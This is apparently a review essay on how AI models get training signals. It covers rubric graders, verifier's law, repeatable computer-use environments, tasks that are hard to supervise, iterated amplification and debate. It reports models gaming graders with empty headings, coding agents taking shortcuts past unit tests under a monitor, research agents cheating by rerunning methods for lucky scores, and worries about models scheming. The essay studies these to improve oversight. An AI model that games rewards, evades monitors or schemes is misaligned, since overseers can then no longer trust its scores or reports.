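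Both graders' scores rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The training grader's errors were almost all in the model's favour. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied items about structure but contained little information.

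The stronger grader is also a language model, so its score could be wrong. Being too harsh by a fixed amount would not explain why its score fell while the other grader's rose, but the stronger grader could still be unfairly harsh towards the new style of answer. The empty headings and lists make this less likely, though marks from physicians would be better evidence.

Yang and colleagues address this problem by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's items at each training step, as Scale Labs summarised in a post on 10 September 2026. All attempts at a question are graded on the same remaining items, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one item then earns nothing when that item is left out. In the warfarin example, plain language would count at only some steps.

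Leaving out half the items raised the stronger grader's average score late in training by 2.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 points on science. Leaving out similar items together helped further, because a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same trick. But the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. On medical questions, the best scores during training were about the same whether or not items were left out, so a developer who checks regularly with a stronger grader could get much of the benefit by stopping early.

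Motwani and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fiction. With a fixed rubric, the reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's stories did not get consistently better. Their alternative adds a new rubric item every 100 training steps. The new item gets half the total weight, and the earlier items share the other half. For each item, a frozen copy of the starting model compares the stories in a group two at a time, and a story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

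Comparisons avoid the ceiling that absolute marks reach, because some very good stories still win more often than others. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. People preferred its stories to those of the starting model 70.5% of the time, which is better evidence than another grader's score. The method depends on a model recognising a better story more reliably than it can write one, and may not help where this isn't the case.

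### Improving the grader along with the model

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that no fixed grader stays useful as a model improves. Its experiments cover web pages, whole programs and the monitoring of shortcuts.

For web pages, a grader first marked the code and screenshots against rubrics averaging 25.9 items. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Unreliable marks can still produce a good ranking of models when averaged over hundreds of tasks, but training uses the mark for each attempt. Models trained on marks for code and screenshots also learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores.

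The team then built a grader that tests the page. One model plans a series of clicks and other actions, a program carries them out in a real browser, and another model scores what happened. Using this grader as the training reward led to better pages without the growth in length. In a separate test, the team used the grader to pick the best of every four attempts and trained a model to imitate those picks. The model's score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

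For whole programs written from a description, the team revised the grader's instructions five times. It tested each version on up to four programs per task, using existing unit tests as an approximate ground truth.

| Version | Change to the instructions | Picked the best program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests instead of only reading the code | 57.9% |
| 2 | Check that the whole program works | 63.9% |
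| 3 | Do not repair the code or make excuses for it | 62.4% |
| 4 | Read only the relevant parts of the code | 67.4% |
| 5 | Follow many more detailed rules | 59.6% |

More detailed instructions eventually made the grader worse, apparently because it could not follow them all. Even version 4 was only a limited improvement on version 1. It picked the best program more often, but the average loss in test score barely changed (0.086 and 0.089), so its wrong choices must have been worse.

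The team also used a grader to select training examples. A model trained on 9,139 selected examples scored 23.52, compared with 21.61 for one trained on the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 examples gave 24.75, so selection was mainly useful for improving results with a smaller dataset.

The experiment that came closest to improving a grader alongside a model used coding tasks with unit tests. A monitor read the record of each attempt and penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. After each round of training, a software agent examined recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added these to the monitor before the next round. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

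The same monitor classified passes as clean, so a pass that used a shortcut it missed was counted as clean. The rise in clean passes is still too large to dismiss, and updating the monitor is sensible when the model's shortcuts change. The Qwen Team suggests regular updates to the grader's own judgement as further research, so these results are not a test of its full proposal.

### Judging research proposals

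A grader is hardest to evaluate on tasks without a unit test or reference answer. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether language models could judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to rate them.

The benchmark treated these researchers' preferences as the correct answers. Four people independently rated each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was highly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Nobody carried out the projects to see which produced better research.

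Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. No other model did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the researcher 77% of the time. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to.

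The benchmark is weighted towards clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' preferences matched each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. A model trained to predict such preferences might learn what this group of researchers likes without learning which projects succeed. The test is small, so the models' scores are uncertain, but a score of 60% on pairs chosen for their clarity is too low for a dependable training reward.

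### A third kind of signal

A model grader's mark is automatic by the definition used for checkers, since a program computes it without a person looking at the attempt. But the standard it applies comes from people, and applying that standard takes judgement. Unit tests also contain human decisions, but running a finished test requires no further interpretation, whereas a criterion such as "plain language" has to be interpreted for every new answer. Such marks are best treated as a third kind of signal, in which a model applies human criteria automatically. Reward models also belong in this category, although they learn the criteria from examples instead of being given them in writing.

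VeriFree is closer to an answer key, because a person or program has already decided the correct answer. The proof grader started with experts' marks and later learned from other graders' labels, so its connection to human judgement became less direct.

The criteria may be wrong, or the grader may apply them wrongly, and these errors need different remedies. Dash and colleagues measured the two separately in shorter training runs with their larger grader. Generated checklists gave an IFEval score of 84.00%. Checklists of the true requirements raised it to 86.58%, and replacing the grader with the exact program raised it to 87.20%. In this case, errors in the checklists lowered the score by about 2.6 points and grading errors by only 0.6, so better checklists would have helped more than a better grader.

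Model graders also share weaknesses with both checkers and human raters. Like checkers, they score enough attempts for a model to learn to exploit their errors. Like human raters, they can make systematic errors. If a grader always scores bulleted lists too highly, having it grade the same answer eight times does not help. Finding that kind of error requires a different source of evidence, such as expert judgement, the result of running a program or the eventual outcome of a research project.

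## What leaves a task without either signal

A grader is useful only if it can recognise good work. Researchers often expect that it can, because checking an answer tends to be easier than finding one. Wei gives the example of Instagram's website, which would take a team of engineers years to code, but which anyone can check by using it for a few minutes. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a test of web research, can require searching hundreds of websites, while checking a proposed answer is often much quicker.

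For other tasks, checking an answer takes as much work as producing one, or more. The obvious way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again. Understanding someone else's data-processing program well enough to trust it can take as long as writing a new one. Checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing the essay did.

In July 2025 Wei turned this observation into what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task trainable:

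1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The score follows the real quality of a solution closely.
5. The score ranks solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Quick checks allow more training steps in the same time, and accurate scores make each step more informative. The fifth condition matters least, because averaging passes and fails over many problems also gives a graded measure.

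Wei's main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks were easy to check and that models have since solved them. But he also says that it would be hard for a benchmark to become popular without meeting the first four conditions. The benchmarks therefore include few tasks that don't meet those conditions, and provide little evidence about how training on such tasks would go. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so years of unsuccessful training on a task would not refute it.

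### Whether checking is easier in general

Computer science is a major source of the belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The class of problems called NP contains, roughly, those whose solutions a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists think some of these problems can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for those problems. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this doesn't show that checking is easier than solving for problems outside NP.

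Halting is the standard counterexample to the idea that checking an example is always easier than producing one. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no program can determine, for every program it might receive, whether that program halts.

One reply is that a checker does not have to handle every case. Someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a simpler one. A checker could accept only programs without loops or self-reference. It would reject many programs that halt, but it would never accept one that doesn't, and a model trained on its scores would learn to write programs that are easy to check. Engineers often take a similar approach. For example, many websites require users to write in a simple format that cannot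 express anything dangerous, because it is hard to be sure that a given piece of raw HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless.

Another reply is to demand evidence along with the answer. Multiplying 89 by 97 gives 8,633, but someone who sees only 8,633 has to search for the factors to learn that it is the product of two primes. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. If the person who chose the primes also provides them, the check takes one multiplication and a quick test that both are prime. The program verifiers described earlier also require evidence, in the form of a proof along with the code.

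Both replies are weaker when the claim is that something is absent. Somebody who finds a security hole in a program can usually demonstrate it, but to establish that no hole exists, a checker has to consider everything an attacker might try. Finding and fixing holes improves the program, but finding no more may only mean that the search was not good enough. People also might not recognise some flaws even after someone pointed them out. Few clear examples of such flaws are known, but people would tend to overlook them even if they were common.

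Training makes this harder because it favours whatever the checker accepts, as the 2024 experiments on misleading human raters showed. So the replies work best where developers can require simple solutions or proofs, and where little is lost when an attempt is rejected.

### Attempts that can be repeated

All five of Wei's conditions concern the check. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, adds one about the attempts. He argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel, each from the same starting point. This is easy in programming, where a thousand copies of a model can each receive the same codebase with the same missing feature.

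If a question allows only one attempt, GRPO can't learn from the attempt's reward, because that reward equals the average of its group and the advantage is zero however well the attempt went. Other training methods can learn from one attempt per question, but they still need a great many attempts, because current models learn much less from each example than people do.

Patel's test case is computer use, where he observed much slower progress than in mathematics or programming, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. Part of his explanation is that a thousand agents cannot practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers could build copies of popular websites, but this took a lot of labour. He expected rapid progress once models could build faithful copies themselves.

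Results on short tasks had already improved quickly. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in the benchmark's corrected version, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for people. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.4%, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. However, these tasks are fairly easy. Many take fewer than ten steps, and an Epoch AI analysis cited by Digitalic found that about 15% needed only typed commands.

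*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, is a much harder test. Its 108 tasks each take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. In June 2026 the best model, again Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that agents mostly failed because they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check their own work. They rarely failed at clicking or coding.

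By November, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page with 44.3%. The page also lists the same model at the same effort setting with 31.4%, with no explanation for the difference, so the improvement since June could be from 11 to 24 points. Either figure is substantial progress for five months, but the best agents still completed almost none of the longest tasks.

The benchmark runs on 31 imitation websites that restart in exactly the same state, the kind of environment Patel said developers lacked. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes an equivalent for Apple computers, a benchmark whose simulated Macs start in about 30 seconds. Each simulated Mac stores only its own changes to a shared base, so many can run on one server. These results fit Patel's view that a lack of repeatable environments was holding back computer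 use. They are weaker evidence that such environments caused the progress, because the companies also changed much else about their models.

Repeated attempts also reveal unreliability. On the Mac benchmark, the best system solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries, but only 58.6% in all four. Checking the final state cannot explain such failures, so *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. It uses model graders, based on 67,000 human annotations, to judge which subgoals an agent achieved.

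### Six causes of a missing signal

A large computer network is too big for anyone to inspect fully. In a network of 10,000 machines with 20 security settings each, checking every setting for one minute would take about 3,300 hours, or some 20 months of full-time work. Many weaknesses arise only from how two machines interact, and there are about 50 million pairs. The defender has to close every gap, because an attacker needs only one. A year without a known break-in is little help as a score, since the network may have been secure, lucky, or broken into without anyone noticing.

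Sometimes the evidence is small enough to read, but no judge has the knowledge to assess it. For example, a model may be asked to report what it knows about a subject its judges do not understand. The judges can check its reports on familiar subjects, but on this one they cannot tell a true report from a convincing false one. If some expert knows the answer, the only obstacle is the cost of consulting them. The signal is missing when nobody knows, as could happen if a model's argument depended on concepts that people have never developed.

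People can measure the results of an economic policy, but only years later. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million scored attempts. If 200 countries each tried one new policy every five years, collecting that many results would take about 130,000 years. Each result would also be hard to interpret, because wars, harvests and other governments' decisions affect an economy over the same five years. The developer would also have replaced the model that gave the advice long before the first results arrived.

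An election has a clear result on a known date, but nobody can run it again. Patel uses Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate campaign as an example. A campaign makes thousands of decisions but gets only one result, so it's unclear which decisions helped. Polls give earlier feedback, but they cannot show how the same voters would have reacted to a different speech on the same day. Developers could simulate the voters with language models and rerun the campaign as often as they liked, but a model trained this way would learn what persuades simulated voters, which might differ from what persuades real ones. Patel also gives court cases, trading and building a business as examples.

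Some tests are possible but too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients directly tests whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient. Medicine can move from cells to patients in small steps. Griffin suspects that no such steps exist for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people. Deploying it to see whether it is safe could be catastrophic, and safer tests may not answer that question.

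Finally, experts may differ on what counts as good, which may be one reason the researchers who rated AI safety proposals so often disagreed. If one expert wants research that is useful next year and another wants research that might transform the field, collecting more opinions only shows which view is more popular. A developer can still train on the majority's choices, but this adopts the majority's standard without showing that it is the right one.

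### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, define three kinds of task, which don't correspond one-to-one with these causes. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically wrong.

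Fuzzy tasks are often easy to supervise. Recognising a bus in a picture is one example, and Bowkis and colleagues count writing as another. They think models write well because human feedback on writing is reliable, not because training on mathematics and programming carried over to it. If so, models' good writing is weak evidence that they will learn tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

Their scale does not measure whether attempts can be repeated. Winning an election is crisp because everyone accepts the count, but a model cannot practise it. A developer therefore needs to know both how well people can judge a result and how many results training can produce.

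The institute's main concern is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers hope AI agents will do more and more of this research, with each generation helping to make the next one safe. At each stage, somebody has to estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They call this estimate an overall safety assessment and argue that producing it involves several tasks that are hard to supervise.

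One task without either signal is judging how much the available safety tests reveal about a model's behaviour in real use. Researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and observe whether it does, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Research on making models more capable is easier to check, because researchers can train a model and measure its score.

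Another difficulty is combining evidence that is not independent. Suppose the probability that a model is scheming is 1 in 2 before any research, and each favourable result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent favourable studies reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, they count as one study, and the probability is 1 in 4. Each study could be sound given its assumptions, and the overall conclusion could still be badly overconfident. Agents trained in the same way may share assumptions without anyone noticing.

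Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully.

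In most fields, later work exposes errors that reviewers missed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and new theory led physicists to drop the idea. The institute argues that alignment research may not get the chance to correct its errors this way, because the first sign of an error could be the deployment of a dangerous model.

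This argument is strongest for systems far beyond those that exist today. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, for instance because the models write down what they intend to do. Companies can deploy such models, observe failures and correct them. The argument depends on failures later becoming both harder to detect and much more damaging. Nobody knows when that will happen, or whether lessons from weaker models will still apply.

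### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to automate the part of alignment research that already has a score (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Anthropic Fellows Program, August 2026). They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour with public benchmarks, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and leaking private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could also read the other agents' results.

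Each failure had between three and five benchmarks. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. If a method closes half the gap on one of two benchmarks and none on the other, an ordinary average gives 0.25 but the geometric mean gives 0, so an agent cannot succeed by exploiting a single benchmark.

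The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. The researchers hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, another model invented new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better in almost every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and graded these scenarios, so the results may still reflect a model grader's errors.

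Some of the improvement may have come with a loss of general ability. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their samples were too small to reliably detect a drop of about 11 points. Scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so it includes some luck. A comparison of 30 runs that started from a human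 idea with 30 that did not is more informative. The two groups did about equally well. When a program can score the result within an hour, it may matter little whether an expert chooses the starting point.

A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%), though it may have missed some. In 26 of these, the agents reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating.

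These results are consistent with the institute's argument. Chen and colleagues cite it and deliberately chose tasks with objective scores. Their results show that a good deal of alignment research is crisp once somebody has built the benchmarks, which is a reason for optimism about known failures. People still had to decide which behaviours to measure and whether each benchmark measured them well. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents would have nothing to work towards on a new kind of failure for which no benchmark exists. Judging whether a model with good scores on all ten benchmarks is safe to deploy is still the kind of task that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise.

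### Whether science checks itself

Science often has these problems too, even though experiments decide which theories are right. For a new theory, often neither the statement nor the standard for judging it is fixed in advance. Mathematics can come close to avoiding most of these problems. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a program can check every step. Both the theorem and the standard for a proof were fixed in advance.

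A decisive test of an idea can take a very long time. Aristarchus proposed in ancient Greece that the Earth moves round the Sun. Critics objected that the nearer stars should then appear to shift against the more distant ones over the year, and nobody could see such a shift. Their logic was sound, but the shift was too small to see without good instruments. Friedrich Bessel first measured it in 1838.

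Astronomers had accepted the theory long before then, but a simple score would not have led them to it. When Copernicus published his version in 1543, its predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which astronomers had refined for centuries. A checker that compared each theory with the known positions of the planets would therefore have given Ptolemy's the higher score. Copernicus's theory explained more naturally why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but someone had to judge how much that mattered. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus go through phases like the Moon's, as Copernicus's system implied, but the phases also fitted Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth.

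Past success is also an unreliable guide. In the 1840s Uranus was drifting from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was responsible and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory, turning 43 arcseconds per century more than predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but it does not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy by replacing Newton's theory of gravity with general relativity. A grader that had learned from Neptune would have rewarded the wrong explanation of Mercury's orbit, and its judgment would have been hard to criticize on the evidence available at the time.

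Even the aether was not disproved by a single experiment. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it in 1887, but physicists of the time could take this as ruling out only one theory of the aether. Einstein dispensed with it altogether in his special theory of relativity in 1905.

So scientists do correct their theories, but often too slowly to train a model. Some checks in the same history were much quicker. Once Le Verrier had predicted Neptune's position, astronomers only had to look. A model could practise making such predictions and learn to fit a theory to existing data. Choosing which theory deserves decades of further work is a different task, and researchers often settle how they should have judged the choice only after it has succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues add that correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses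 are harder to test than in physics.

The table sorts eight tasks by the main cause of the missing signal, although some tasks have several causes. The last column gives a narrower question about each task that a person or program can answer, but the answer is only a proxy for success at the task.

| Task | Main cause | What a person or program can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Securing a large network | Too much to observe | Whether a reported weakness is real |
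| Reporting facts that the judges do not know | No judge has the knowledge | Reports on facts they do know |
| Setting economic policy | Results come years later | Short-term economic forecasts |
| Choosing between scientific theories | Results may come decades later | Fit with existing observations |
| Running an election campaign | Nobody can rerun it | Reactions to a single advertisement |
| Building a business | Nobody can rerun it | Performance in a simulated market |
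| Deciding whether a superintelligent AI is safe to deploy | The direct test is too dangerous | Behaviour on benchmarks and in weaker models |
| Choosing which research to fund | Experts disagree on the standard | Agreement with a chosen group of experts |

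## Building a signal from smaller tasks and from argument

A person can often check whether one reported weakness in a large computer network is real, even though nobody can watch every machine on it. Several proposals would build a training signal for a whole task from small judgements like this one. Some split the task into parts that people or models can handle. In others, two models argue about an answer, so the judge only has to settle the point on which they disagree.

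### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person and several copies of a model answer a question together, and the model then learns to give the same answer alone. Christiano and colleagues call the person $H$, the model $X$ and the team $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. Training repeats four steps:

1. The person receives a question $Q$ and asks a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the model answers it. The person then asks another, until they have asked a fixed number.
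3. The person combines the replies into an answer $A$.
4. Supervised learning trains the model to produce $A$ when it receives $Q$, without the smaller questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions easy enough to do without help. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the model for the easy questions and answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns in turn. The method works as long as the person and copies of the model together do better than one copy alone.

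A person could not help answer every training question, so another model, $H'$, learns to imitate the person's decisions about what to ask and how to combine the replies. $H'$ then produces most of the training answers. The person has to keep supplying new examples because the replies that $H'$ combines change as $X$ improves.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar loop, by imitating a stronger version of itself that searched ahead. The rules of Go determined who had won, but amplification has no outside score. Its only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines replies.

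One of the experiments in the 2018 paper involves permutations, which are rules for rearranging a fixed set of things. Suppose a machine shuffles 64 cards in exactly the same way every time, and $\sigma(x)$ is the new position of the card that was at position $x$. The question is where a card will be after 13 shuffles, or $\sigma^{13}(x)$. The person can look up the result of one shuffle, and splits longer questions with this rule:

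$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

To find where a card goes after 13 shuffles, or $\sigma^{13}$, the person splits them into six, six and one. The person asks the model where the card goes after six shuffles, asks where a card at that new position goes after six more, and looks up the last shuffle. Six shuffles split into three and three, and each three into single shuffles, which the person can look up without the model.

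The model learns these in the opposite order. It learns three shuffles from the person's lookups, six from its own answers about three, and 13 from its own answers about six. After training, it answers the question about 13 shuffles directly, perhaps by a very different method from the one that produced its training answers.

### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five tasks of this kind. The table gives a simplified splitting rule for each task and the number of times the researchers had to consult $H$ about how to split questions and combine replies.

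| Task | How to split a question | Queries to $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a variable in a chain of definitions | Look up its definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Follow repeated shuffles | Follow half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Add up the values of all codes that fit a pattern | Set the first unknown digit to 0, then to 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Find the label of a connected group of points | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
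| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers for these tasks, roughly a thousand times the number of queries to $H$. Amplification took at most modestly more training steps. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because $X$ and $H'$ had to work together to produce each training answer.

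The experiments used a short program in the role of $H$ instead of a person, and the program always split questions correctly. They therefore show that a model can learn stably from answers built from its own earlier answers, but they provide no evidence that people can split real questions.

They also give some information about how errors build up. Suppose a model answers the easiest questions correctly 99% of the time, and answering a question at each higher level requires two correct answers from the level below and adds a 1% chance of error. Five levels up, only 53% of the answers would be right. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly from each level to the next, but not enough to stop the model from learning the tasks.

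Two precautions probably helped. The researchers made the problems larger only after the model had matched at least 85% of its training answers. $H$ also returned a question mark when the replies were inconsistent, for example when the supposed next point on a route was not connected to the starting point. Many real questions have no such quick consistency test.

### Splitting the evaluation of a transit system

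The 2018 paper also sketches how a person might compare two designs for a public transit system. The person could first ask which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. These questions are still too large, so the person or the model splits them again.

- **Usefulness** depends on which routes and groups of passengers each design serves well, how many people will use it, and how often it will be delayed.
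- **Cost** includes construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. To estimate construction costs, someone can find comparable projects and work out how this one differs from them.
- **Weighing present costs against later ones** requires an estimate of the interest rate on the debt and a view of how much the city should value the future.

The split does not have to be efficient. Even if ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the team. Some of the questions require value judgements, such as how much extra cost is acceptable to serve a poorly connected district. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn these values from how people combine the replies.

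This is only a sketch, and nobody trained a model on it. Splitting the question makes each judgement smaller but does not supply missing facts. A forecast of passenger numbers may still be wrong without anyone discovering the error until the system opens.

Interactions between the parts are another difficulty. OpenAI suggests splitting the task of defending a computer network into questions about attacks on its servers, attacks on its routers, and how those attacks might combine. The last question can be the hardest, because a large network has too many pairs of machines to ask about each one separately.

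### Summarising whole books

OpenAI soon tried a version of the idea with real people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), labellers trained GPT-3 to summarise novels that the labellers had not read. A program cut each book into passages. People wrote summaries of some passages and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model learned from both the written summaries and the comparisons, much as InstructGPT later did. The program then joined the model's summaries, and people trained the same model to summarise the combined text. This step was repeated until one summary covered the whole book.

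The books averaged more than 100,000 words. If labellers had read a whole book for each judgement, every label would have cost over 50 times as much.

Wu and colleagues tested the result on 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and each rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5. Some human summaries also received these ratings. On average, however, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like a list of events.

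Errors built up more visibly here than in the toy tasks. Summaries of whole books received lower ratings than the model's work on any single step. Labellers at the higher levels compared a summary only with the text the model had summarised, which was itself a set of summaries, so they had no way to notice mistakes in that text.

Some of the mistakes came from splitting the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter shows that he wanted a dance. A mystery novel may mention a crucial clue long before it seems important, and a love story may develop through details too small to appear in any chapter summary. Wu and colleagues leave open which tasks people can split without losing this kind of information.

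More training at the higher levels did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as one trained on every level of the whole book, and the last model trained on whole books was worse than the one before it.

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once. Current models can read a whole novel, so they no longer need to split one up to summarize it. But a person who has to judge thousands of summaries still cannot read every book, and may still need the work split into smaller pieces.

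### Help with judging

Wu and colleagues also describe their method as a form of recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. In this approach, models help people evaluate attempts at a task, and the people's judgements are used to train a reward model for that task. A model trained on those rewards can then help people evaluate a harder task. In the book experiment, summaries of individual passages helped labellers judge the summary of a longer section.

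The main difference from the 2018 amplification experiments is that the model learns from a reward instead of imitating an answer. Christiano and colleagues expected many uses of amplification to need rewards too, so the two proposals are closely related.

A simpler kind of help is critique, in which a model points out faults in an attempt and a person checks whether they are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which critiques helped people find errors in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented faults. The 2022 study also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether checking models' work with their help would get easier or harder as they improve.

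### Debate

Critique becomes debate when two models compete to convince a judge. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train both models, with the judge's decision as the reward.

Amanda Askell illustrated it in a talk that year with the example of choosing a bicycle. One model recommends a road bike, and the other recommends a cheaper bike with a single gear. The first points out that the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills. If the buyer cares most about this, the second model has no true reply that would change the buyer's mind and should concede, so the buyer doesn't have to read any reviews.

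The argument for debate is that a judge can settle a large question by checking a small part of it. Suppose a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. To check everything, a judge would have to check a million facts. In a debate, the opponent picks out the false claim at each level, so after six choices the judge has to check only one fact.

According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the original paper's formal result is that debate between two perfect players lets a judge limited to fast computation answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

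Askell also described a trial with human debaters. Both debaters could see a picture of a dog, while the judge could see only a blank screen. One debater had to tell the truth and the other had to lie. They revealed small areas of the picture and argued about what each showed, and at the end they could reveal a single pixel. The judges did fairly well, but this was a favourable case because the picture contained evidence that neither debater could dispute once it was visible.

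### What a critic adds for a weaker judge

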